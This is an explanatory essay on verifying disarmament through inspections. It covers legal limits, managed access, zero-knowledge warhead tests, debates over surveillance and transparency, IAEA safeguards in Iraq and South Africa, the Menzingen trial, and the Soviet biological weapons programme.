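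If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the US government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law, and must describe the place it wants to search and the things it wants to seize. This is a much higher standard than the OPCW's, under which an inspection goes ahead by default. A foreign government that wanted to protect its spies might give the OPCW enough information to start an inspection but too little for an American judge to issue a warrant. The convention partly allows for this by taking the host's constitutional rules on searches into account. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no court has had to decide such a case.

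Inspectors under a universal agreement would struggle to get either kind of warrant. If they picked an ordinary warehouse at random, they would have no probable cause, and the warehouse would not belong to an industry with reporting duties. Congress could extend those duties to more industries. The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines. It might accept similar rules for companies that make synthetic DNA or run large data centres, but it would be very unlikely to accept them for every building in the country.

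Congress also added two restrictions that the Constitution doesn't require. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go abroad for analysis, so a state that accused the United States would have to accept results from a laboratory there. The President may also refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention gives its members no such veto, and if every government claimed one, the right to inspect undeclared sites would have little value.

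The law bars inspectors from examining a firm's research, patent, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. If the government acquires confidential business information, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts it from release under the Freedom of Information Act. According to PolicyRisk's summary of that provision, *Title 22, §6744*, American officials who deliberately leak such information face up to five years in prison, and the same rules apply to OPCW staff. The government may disclose the information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but a presidential order reprinted in the U.S. Code forbids disclosure that conflicts with national security or law enforcement.

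Under open publication, some disclosures that are now crimes would become rights. For example, an inspector might photograph a violation with a firm's secret process visible in the background. A workable rule would protect her if she published the photograph as evidence, but let the firm sue her if she sold a copy to a competitor.

### Managed access

Once inspectors are inside a site, the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let the host remove papers from desks, cover equipment, switch off screens and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random, and has to prepare without knowing which ones they will choose. If one of 40 rooms contains forbidden work and the inspectors can choose 10, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If four rooms contain it, the chance is about 70%.

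The narrower the inspectors' question, the easier it is to answer without exposing the host's secrets. An inspector looking for a large chemical reactor can ignore a covered machine the size of a microwave oven, and can take a wipe sample from a pipe without learning what the factory earns. But an inspector who wants to know the purpose of a biological experiment may need to read the notebook that the host has put away.

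Nuclear inspectors borrowed managed access from the chemical convention. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, an expert group advised the IAEA to draw on the convention's challenge inspections, including managed access. Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues analyse this recommendation in *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (1995). In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more access to undeclared places and let hosts protect commercial secrets there. Governments probably accepted the added access more easily because they could protect these secrets.

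Managed access and open publication work against each other. A host that trusts inspectors to keep a secret can briefly remove a cover to settle a doubt. If the inspectors are free to publish whatever they see, the host has to assume that competitors and foreign officers will learn of it, so it will leave the cover on. The host might show more if the inspectors published their conclusion at once and kept the detailed evidence confidential unless the host disputed the conclusion, but then the public would have to trust the conclusion without seeing that evidence.

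### Information barriers

Nuclear warheads are especially hard to inspect because almost any useful measurement reveals something about their design, and publishing a design would help other countries build bombs. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* reports that past agreements limited missiles, bombers and submarines instead of verifying warheads, partly because verification might expose classified information. If deeper disarmament involved dismantling warheads without verifying them, a country could hand over a convincing dummy and keep the real warhead.

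An information barrier is a device that measures an object but shows the inspector only whether it passed. It might record gamma rays from a sealed container, check them for the pattern of weapons-grade plutonium, and turn on a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists built one together in a project that began in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project also tested whether such a country could help verify disarmament without learning how to make a bomb.

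The host fears that a hidden chip in the box that measures the warhead will record the measurements, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch will falsely turn the light green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard for either side to approve. The inspector would like to take the box apart after the test, but the host will not want it to leave because it has measured a warhead.

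### The zero-knowledge warhead test

The same three researchers proposed a test whose raw results the inspector can safely see. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) define it as a proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is valid.

An example with marbles shows how the method works. Suppose a woman wants to prove to an inspector that two closed cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that the number is 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which bucket to empty into which cup, then counts the marbles in each cup. Both totals are 100, the number they agreed on beforehand, so he learns only that the cups originally held the same number.

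If the cups held 30 and 20, she could try to cheat by preparing buckets of 70 and 80. But half the time the inspector would pair them the other way round and find totals of 110 and 90.

In the version that Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, describe, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that they both accept as genuine. The inspector might choose it at random from missiles in service, on the assumption that a country would not deploy fakes. The host then presents a second warhead, which it claims is identical.

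2. The host secretly prepares two arrays of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The host loads the arrays in advance with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If the host expects 1,200 counts behind a dense part of the warhead, it preloads that detector with about 3,800. If it expects 4,000 behind a thinner part, it preloads about 1,000.

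3. The inspector chooses at random which array to use with which warhead.

4. A machine fires high-energy neutrons through each warhead into its array.

5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match and the host has been honest, every detector shows about 5,000, and the image is blank. If somebody has removed or replaced part of the second warhead, some of the counts will be too high or too low.

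The random variation in the counts must not reveal the design either. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, which is about 71 for a count of 5,000. If the host preloaded exactly 3,800 bubbles, only the other 1,200 would vary, and the inspector could work out the density of that part of the inspected item from the unusually small variation. The preloaded number must vary in the same random way as a real neutron count, so that every total varies by about 71.

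A host with a fake warhead could make one array to match the genuine warhead and another to match the fake, but the inspector chooses at random which array goes with which warhead, so the host would have only a 50% chance of getting the pairing it wanted. With new arrays and a new random choice each round, its chance of passing five rounds would be one in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

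The blank image protects a host's secrets only if its warheads match. If they differ, the pattern of errors reveals something about the difference. This is a useful penalty for cheating, but an honest host could also expose part of a design by placing a warhead slightly crooked.

The 2014 results came from computer calculations, which suggested that the test could detect the removal of material while revealing nothing about a genuine warhead. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes later experiments in which Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them. They used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in different arrangements, and the detectors could distinguish a matching arrangement from a false one.

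Neutrons at this energy show the shape and density of an object well, but they don't easily distinguish uranium suitable for a bomb from ordinary uranium. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested another method that can tell isotopes of uranium apart. They sent high-energy X-rays through an object and then through a foil. In a real inspection, the host would keep the foil's composition secret, so the inspector could compare two warheads without working out what either contained. The method distinguished mock warheads containing depleted uranium from hoaxes containing lead instead. Neither team used a real warhead, which would be harder to align and would emit radiation of its own.

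Both methods show only that two objects are alike, so two identical fakes would pass. They also can't find a warhead that the host hasn't declared. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* suggests that the approach could be used to compare personal or confidential data without measuring the data first. An inspector might then be able to check a personal computer for a known forbidden file without reading the owner's letters. But this wouldn't find a new virus or weapon design, because there would be no reference copy to compare it with.

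### Brin's two cities

These tools control how much an inspector sees, but somebody still has to decide who inspects and who checks the inspectors. David Brin would give everyone the power to inspect. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters, and an officer arresting a shoplifter is careful to respect her rights because strangers may be watching. Homes remain off limits. Brin thinks that no law can stop the spread of cameras and that people can choose only who controls them.

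The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual transparency works only between equals. In his example, a police officer who asks for a citizen's identification can use it to search databases or open a police record, but the citizen gains no comparable power from seeing the officer's. Schneier suggests treating a person's power as an exponent on the value of information. Taken literally, this means that doubling the information doubles its value to somebody with an exponent of one, and multiplies it by eight for somebody with an exponent of three. States are unequal too, and a superpower could do far more with a map of a small country's bases than the small country could with a map of the superpower's.

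Brin answers that secrecy helps the powerful even more. In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, he argues that citizens can pool their power in campaigning organisations, and that any rule exposing only dangerous elites would leave those elites to decide who counts as dangerous. He also gives the example of a restaurant, where people rarely eavesdrop because other diners can catch them. An inspectorate could apply the same principle by publishing a log of every search and who ordered it.

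Brin's reply is convincing for large organisations but much less so for individuals. A human rights group can use a ministry's records against the ministry, but it can do little for a shopkeeper targeted by a corrupt official who has seen his accounts. Schneier supports forced openness for governments and opposes it for ordinary people. A universal agreement that protected private life would therefore be closer to his position than to Brin's, unless its inspections extended to small businesses like the shopkeeper's.

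### Bostrom's surveillance state

Nick Bostrom considers a far more powerful form of surveillance. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at controlling individuals and cooperating with one another. Suppose anyone could make a city-destroying weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and inspecting every military base would not stop them.

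Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI software would analyse the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could send the police. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output, at about $140 per person per year. He says it might become necessary but makes no overall judgment about whether it would be desirable.

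This leaves almost nothing private. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy would endanger everyone else, much like a failed state that harbours pirates. He is less confident that watching citizens would prevent wars or arms races between states, and thinks it could easily make them worse. He looks instead to a global authority that could ban the weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary.

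Even a system that wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000 each year would accuse about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each of the 8,000 people who might want to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning innocent people at about that ratio.

The greater danger is a tyranny that nobody could remove. A government with this system could find its opponents before they had organised. It would need fewer loyal officers than past dictatorships because software would do most of the watching. If it ruled the whole world, dissidents would have no free country to flee to. Bostrom acknowledges much of this danger. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) weighs the costs and benefits and concludes that constant worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea.

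Bostrom replies that careful design could limit abuse. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each user would see only what the task required. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might be less oppressive than one built by frightened governments after a disaster. The system would also take years to build, and the next dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

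Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed similar safeguards. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends that several governments share control of any AI project that might become a world government, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. In a proposal for policing future space settlements, Forethought argues that no government today should hold the surveillance power this would require, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually build AI systems that provably enforce only a few narrow rules, and it would probably oppose the scheme if that proved impossible.

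For now the objection is stronger than the reply. Nobody has built a surveillance system with a provably narrow purpose, and governments that share control can collude. That would change if one person could destroy a city, because a catastrophe on that scale might be as permanent as a tyranny. A universal inspection agreement avoids most of the danger by watching organisations instead of people, but it would miss somebody growing a pathogen in a kitchen. Some of the partial measures Bostrom suggests trying first, such as tracking sales of key laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, might catch that person without surveillance inside homes.

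## Nuclear weapons: tracing uranium and plutonium

Inspectors have a better chance of finding a nuclear weapons programme than a biological or AI programme, because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires an unusual kind of plant. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon normally needs more than 90%. To raise the share, a country has to separate atoms whose weights differ by little more than 1%. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel to extract it.

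Bohr's confidence in inspection rested on this, although he also predicted in 1945 that people would soon find simpler ways to produce the material. One of these, the gas centrifuge, makes inspection harder. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly in a building with wings about 800 metres long. Today several thousand fairly simple centrifuges in a building the size of a large supermarket could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a year. They would use no more electricity than many ordinary factories. Inspectors could still look for the uranium, special metals and trained staff that the operators would need, but a satellite image of the building might show nothing unusual.

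### Keeping the accounts

Most IAEA inspections are a form of bookkeeping. The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

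These figures allow for losses during manufacture, but they are probably too high for a skilled bomb-maker. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the American government has said that 4 kg could be enough. A country with good designs might therefore make two bombs from one significant quantity.

The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming the country has already built and tested everything else. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the same time, although they may take longer in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The table compares the estimates with the detection goals the IAEA has traditionally used.

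| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are weakest for metal. A government that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. Few countries without nuclear weapons hold much of this metal, but the example shows why the IAEA worries more about some materials than others.

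To check a plant's accounts, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

At a power station, the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, so no material should be unaccounted for. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the material flows through pipes as a liquid, and every measurement has some error. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg. If inspectors want to catch 95% of real losses and raise false alarms only 5% of the time, the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3 times the error, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

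Monthly accounts would lower the limit to about 22 kg a month. But if the measurement errors ran in the same direction all year, someone who took 8 kg a month could stay below both limits and have 96 kg by the end of it.

In 2005 the operators of a British plant at Sellafield found that about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed room, probably over about eight months. The fuel contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Nobody had stolen any of it, but the plant's material accounting had not detected the loss quickly.

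The IAEA therefore also watches the material directly. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Inspectors put a seal on a container or door and later check that nobody has replaced or opened the seal. The cameras take pictures often enough that nobody should be able to move a fuel assembly between two frames.

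A government can try to defeat these measures by falsifying records, tampering with seals or replacing fuel with dummies. It can also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. If inspectors know about the other plant, they can counter this by visiting both at once.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories that can measure the enrichment of single uranium particles too small to see. The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds in 2025. If a plant's owner has declared uranium enriched to 4% and a laboratory finds particles enriched to 60%, the owner has to explain them. Inspectors can't tell from a particle how much material the plant made, and the particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. They also have to get into the building, or at least close to it, to take a sample.

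### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check the reactor fuel it had declared, and the accounts balanced. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis worked on a weapons programme that used none of that fuel. The inspectors missed even the weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site they visited, because they could go only to agreed points in the declared buildings. The IAEA had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had no evidence of where they were needed.

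Iraq mainly tried to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then abandoned it as wasteful and published many of the details. Few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it. Iraq made much of the equipment itself, which reduced suspicious imports, and buried the power cables to its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

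Intelligence agencies did little better than the inspectors. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors with much greater powers later found more than twenty.

By then Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium, far less than it needed for a bomb. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government also ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. IAEA inspectors visited in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place, because the Iraqis had not yet started removing it. Bombing disrupted the work in January 1991. Inspectors visited only about every six months, so Iraq might otherwise have finished most of the extraction before they counted the fuel again.

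Iraq had therefore found two ways to evade the inspectors. More frequent visits would have made the crash programme riskier, but even daily visits to the declared fuel would not have exposed Tarmiya.

### What the Additional Protocol opens

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement mentioned earlier. A country that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, enrichment research even if it involves no uranium, factories that make centrifuge parts, and a description of every building on a nuclear site. Under the protocol, the inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door.

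The inspectors' rights are weaker away from declared places. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location in the country. If the government says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. The protocol also forbids the agency to check the additional information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason to visit most of these places. Governments wanted this limit to avoid opening every laboratory and workshop to routine visits.

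By 30 June 2025, 191 states had IAEA safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol. In six of the 144, inspectors see only part of the nuclear industry. These are India and the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain). The other 138 have agreements covering all their nuclear material. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among the countries without an additional protocol.

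Inspectors still need time to check a state after it accepts the protocol. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the agency's findings for 2025, says the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 138 states, one more than in 2023. In the other 63, the agency could confirm only that declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still checking for undeclared work.

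A universal right of entry would apply in every country and replace "every reasonable effort" with a duty to admit inspectors. It would also cover workshops where engineers test a bomb's explosives or electronics without nuclear material. The IAEA's authority over these workshops is disputed, though their work can be the last step before a usable weapon. Under such a right, inspectors would still have needed a lead to reach Tarmiya, but Iraq could not then have offered them a neighbouring site instead.

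Open publication would be an even larger change. The IAEA's detailed annual report on safeguards is confidential. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), an Australian diplomat had to ask the agency's board to release the summary. The public therefore cannot check findings that could lead to sanctions or war. But publishing everything could make governments less cooperative, as with managed access.

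### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989, and workers dismantled the bombs before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not publicly admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, more than a year after IAEA inspectors began checking the country's nuclear material.

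The South African government now invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, within reason. There were no bombs left to count, and the government had destroyed most of the design documents, so the inspectors traced the uranium instead. They used years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared that with the amount the country had declared. They also interviewed people from the programme, examined leftover parts and watched workers fill the shafts of an unused test site in the Kalahari Desert with concrete.

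At first the figures did not match. After more work, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made, and it found no sign of a remaining weapons programme. The agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

Some doubt was unavoidable. Each bomb contained roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, so six of them held about 330 kg. A 10% error in estimating that amount would be 33 kg, which is more than a significant quantity but less than South Africa needed for one of its own simple bombs. The inspectors based their confidence on all the evidence, including the government's willingness to answer awkward questions, rather than on the uranium figures alone.

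South Africa was a relatively easy case because it had one small enrichment plant, surviving records and a government that wanted to be believed. If the government had invited inspectors before dismantling its bombs, they would have had much less to reconstruct, but they might also have learned how to build a bomb.

### The warheads that already exist

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to SIPRI. About 9,614 of these were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired warheads that had not yet been dismantled. Russia and the United States had about 87% of the total.

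Since New START expired, none of the nine nuclear-armed states is known to let foreign inspectors count or examine its warheads under any agreement. The IAEA inspects some facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers, but their governments choose which facilities to offer and can withdraw material from inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections of particular facilities or items. None of these inspections covers weapons, and North Korea admits no inspectors.

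Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN institute UNIDIR, thinks governments could start by letting inspectors confirm that certain sites hold no warheads. His *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a possible agreement under which Russia and the United States would move their shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases where they could load them onto aircraft or missiles. At the time the United States had about 230 of these weapons and Russia an estimated 1,800. Inspectors would visit the emptied storage sites, and neither country would have to reveal how many weapons it owned or how they worked.

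### A trial inspection in Switzerland

On 8 March 2023, UNIDIR and its partners tested the idea at Menzingen, a former Swiss air defence base with 32 bunkers. Six people played inspectors and six played hosts. The hosts supplied a map that marked some buildings as possible weapons stores and others as auxiliary. The inspectors could walk around the whole site but had the right to enter only two of the possible stores.

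The inspectors soon found structures missing from the map, including a bunker just like the marked ones. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors could only photograph and measure the door. Podvig's team had started with a narrow right of entry and found within a morning that it was not enough. He concluded that inspectors should be able to enter every building inside the fence, with covers over any sensitive equipment.

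Simple checks worked surprisingly well. One inspector partly lifted a pallet and judged that the container on it weighed less than 100 kg, which suggested that there was no bomb inside. Tapping on containers also helped identify the empty ones by their sound.

The inspectors then used radiation detectors on closed containers in four other bunkers. Two containers were empty, and two held radioactive material that stood in for a weapon. The inspectors did not know which were which.

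| Bunker | Contents | Measurement | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Empty | 45 neutrons | 28 | False alarm |
| 202 | Californium | 4,485 neutrons | 28 | Correct alarm |
| 204 | Empty | 130 gamma rays above background | 146 | Correctly cleared |
| 205 | Depleted uranium | 1,744 gamma rays above background | 52 | Correct alarm |

To set the neutron threshold, the inspectors measured the natural background, which was 13 counts in 150 seconds. They added four times its square root and rounded up to 28, so that random variation would rarely cause an alarm. The false alarm in bunker 201 almost certainly came from neutrons from the californium next door. After the team removed the radioactive material, a new measurement there gave only 1.5 counts. The gamma-ray test of the other empty container nearly caused a false alarm too, probably because the inspectors had pointed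 the detector in a different direction when they measured the background.

Because of the false alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. In a real dispute, that result could have damaged an honest government. Moving the containers to a clean area before measuring them would probably have prevented the false alarm.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A dishonest host could hide a radioactive source nearby while the inspectors measured the background, then remove the source. If this raised the measured background to 5,000 counts, the threshold would rise to 5,283, and even the container in bunker 202 would pass. Neutron detectors also cannot find weapons that contain only uranium.

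The team also tried to watch the site from space before the inspection, because a host would have at least 24 hours' notice in which to drive its weapons away. The team approached six satellite companies, and two could take suitable pictures in time. Clouds blocked some of the views, but a radar satellite detected what may have been a vehicle on an exit ramp. Gaps in coverage would be a serious problem if the host could predict them, but Podvig argues that it usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know which commercial satellites somebody had hired.

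The experiment showed that a small team can check a known site in a day, but not that such a team would catch a determined cheat. The public had no role in it. The model rules for the inspection would forbid anyone to publish what the inspectors learned unless both governments agreed.

### Why finished warheads are easy to hide

Making the material for a bomb takes years of work at a plant, but a finished warhead can be stored for years with only occasional maintenance. The plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb was about the size of a large orange. A complete B61, the bomb that the United States keeps in Europe, is about 3.6 metres long and 33 centimetres across, so an ordinary lorry could carry several. During the joint experiment on the Black Sea in 1989, a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from a warhead from a few dozen metres away. Nobody could search a whole country that way, and a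 thick layer of concrete or water would make detection harder.

Podvig replies that governments keep nuclear weapons behind special fences with trained guards, and that satellites have photographed most of these places for decades. This is a good argument against a secret store of a thousand warheads, which would need many guards and regular convoys. It is much weaker for ten warheads in an old mine, especially if a government was hiding them as insurance and did not need to use them quickly. Podvig accepts that complete disarmament would require giving inspectors the power to challenge virtually any facility in the country, which is close to a universal right of entry.

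Even with that right, inspectors would not know how many warheads to look for. They could estimate a country's past production of plutonium and uranium, as they did in South Africa, but the large arsenals took decades of production at many plants. In 1996 the American government published a history of its plutonium production, in which the records and the measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes. Measurement errors and material lost in waste and pipes probably explain most of the difference. But 2.8 tonnes equals 350 significant quantities, so a government with similar records could hide enough plutonium for dozens of bombs without forging any documents.

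The zero-knowledge tests described earlier would not find hidden warheads either. Podvig suggests gathering warheads at a few guarded sites and having each country declare how much uranium and plutonium its sites hold. Inspectors would watch the fence and measure the material that came out as workers dismantled the weapons. They could then check the declarations by ordinary accounting without seeing a warhead, but they would need satellite images, old transport records or a witness to find out whether a few warheads had never reached the sites.

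## Biological weapons: why inspection detects less

Inspectors can measure a country's uranium and plutonium and ask about any that is missing. They can't do this with microbes, because microbes multiply. In theory, one gram of bacteria becomes about a tonne after doubling twenty times, so the amount in a laboratory's freezer during a visit is a poor guide to how much was there a month earlier. A government that expects inspectors can destroy its entire stock and later grow a new one from a small vial.

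The buildings can also be small, and the equipment has ordinary uses. Vaccine factories and breweries need fermentation tanks, and a hospital laboratory that studies dangerous germs needs sealed rooms similar to those in a weapons laboratory. Around 1999 a Pentagon team built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to test whether a hostile country or terrorist group could do so unnoticed. The team grew only harmless bacteria, and its purchases aroused no suspicion.

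The *New York Times* revealed the plant in September 2001, along with two other secret projects, including one in which the CIA had copied a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said all this work was defensive, and it probably was, but the government had left it out of its annual biodefence reports to other countries. A foreign inspector who came across the Nevada plant would have seen much the same things whether the Americans meant to use germ weapons or to defend against them.

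In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo grew anthrax bacteria in a building in Tokyo and sprayed them from the roof. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the cult refused to let health officials inside. Officials kept a sample of fluid from the outside of the building, but nobody tested it for anthrax until 1999. The bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. A universal right of entry would have let the officials in, but they were investigating a smell and might not have recognised the anthrax.

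### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. This makes purpose the main test. A scientist who tests an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax and expose animals to it, and so does a weapons designer. Inspectors can infer the purpose from the scale of the work, the secrecy around it and any connection with munitions, but they can't observe it.

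The convention has no inspectorate. When diplomats negotiated it, many governments doubted that germs made useful weapons, and President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969. A ban without inspections seemed to carry little risk, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any other kind. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to demand an inquiry into American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

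Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1987 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Only about half do, and nobody checks the reports. The convention has four full-time staff, and one of their posts runs only until 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would keep that post and add three more. The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, employs about 500 people.

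### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in April 1972, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed germ weapons under the cover of making vaccines and other drugs. At its peak, the whole programme, which included the army's laboratories and several ministries, employed perhaps 60,000 people and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Some factories made ordinary products in peacetime but were ready to switch to weapons if war approached, so even someone inside might have seen nothing illegal.

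Mistrust explains part of this. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had moved their programme somewhere secret. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991. The United States had stopped its programme, and inspectors might have helped to prove it. But the Soviet programme grew far beyond what the government needed to guard against a secret American one, and some of its leaders probably wanted the advantage of being the only side with biological weapons.

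Hardly anyone in the Soviet programme revealed it. If 60,000 people had known about it throughout, even the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model would have implied about a 97% chance of exposure in the 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Many workers knew only their own small part, and all had reason to fear the KGB.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The KGB took away hospital records. The American government raised the matter publicly in March 1980 but had no right to send inspectors. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with medical evidence for the meat story, and several American scientists, including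 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The damage inside the chest showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, whereas infected meat would mainly have harmed the gut.

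The team then used gravestones, an official list of the dead and interviews with relatives to work out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

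All of this evidence came from outside the laboratory. If foreign doctors had been free to enter the city in 1979, and local ones free to speak, they could probably have exposed the leak in weeks instead of 13 years. Autopsy notes are private medical records, so an agreement that protected privacy would have to let investigators use them without publishing names.

### The visits of the 1990s

Private pressure on Moscow after Pasechnik's defection led to a first visit in January 1991, when American and British experts went to four Biopreparat institutes. Alibek, who helped prepare the institutes, later described how staff hid equipment and used up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals. The hosts also warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories would have to spend days in quarantine. Inspectors in any country would find this excuse hard to reject, because quarantine is sometimes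 necessary.

The visitors still learned a lot. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they found a steel chamber that seemed designed for testing explosive germ weapons. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a staff member told the British microbiologist David Kelly that the institute worked with the smallpox virus, although only two laboratories, both elsewhere, had permission to keep it. The hosts denied doing weapons work at either place.

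Soviet experts made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. Alibek saw disused buildings and concluded that the Americans had no programme, but he says his superiors wanted a report claiming the opposite. Inspection can correct a mistaken fear only if the inspectors' government is willing to accept that it was wrong.

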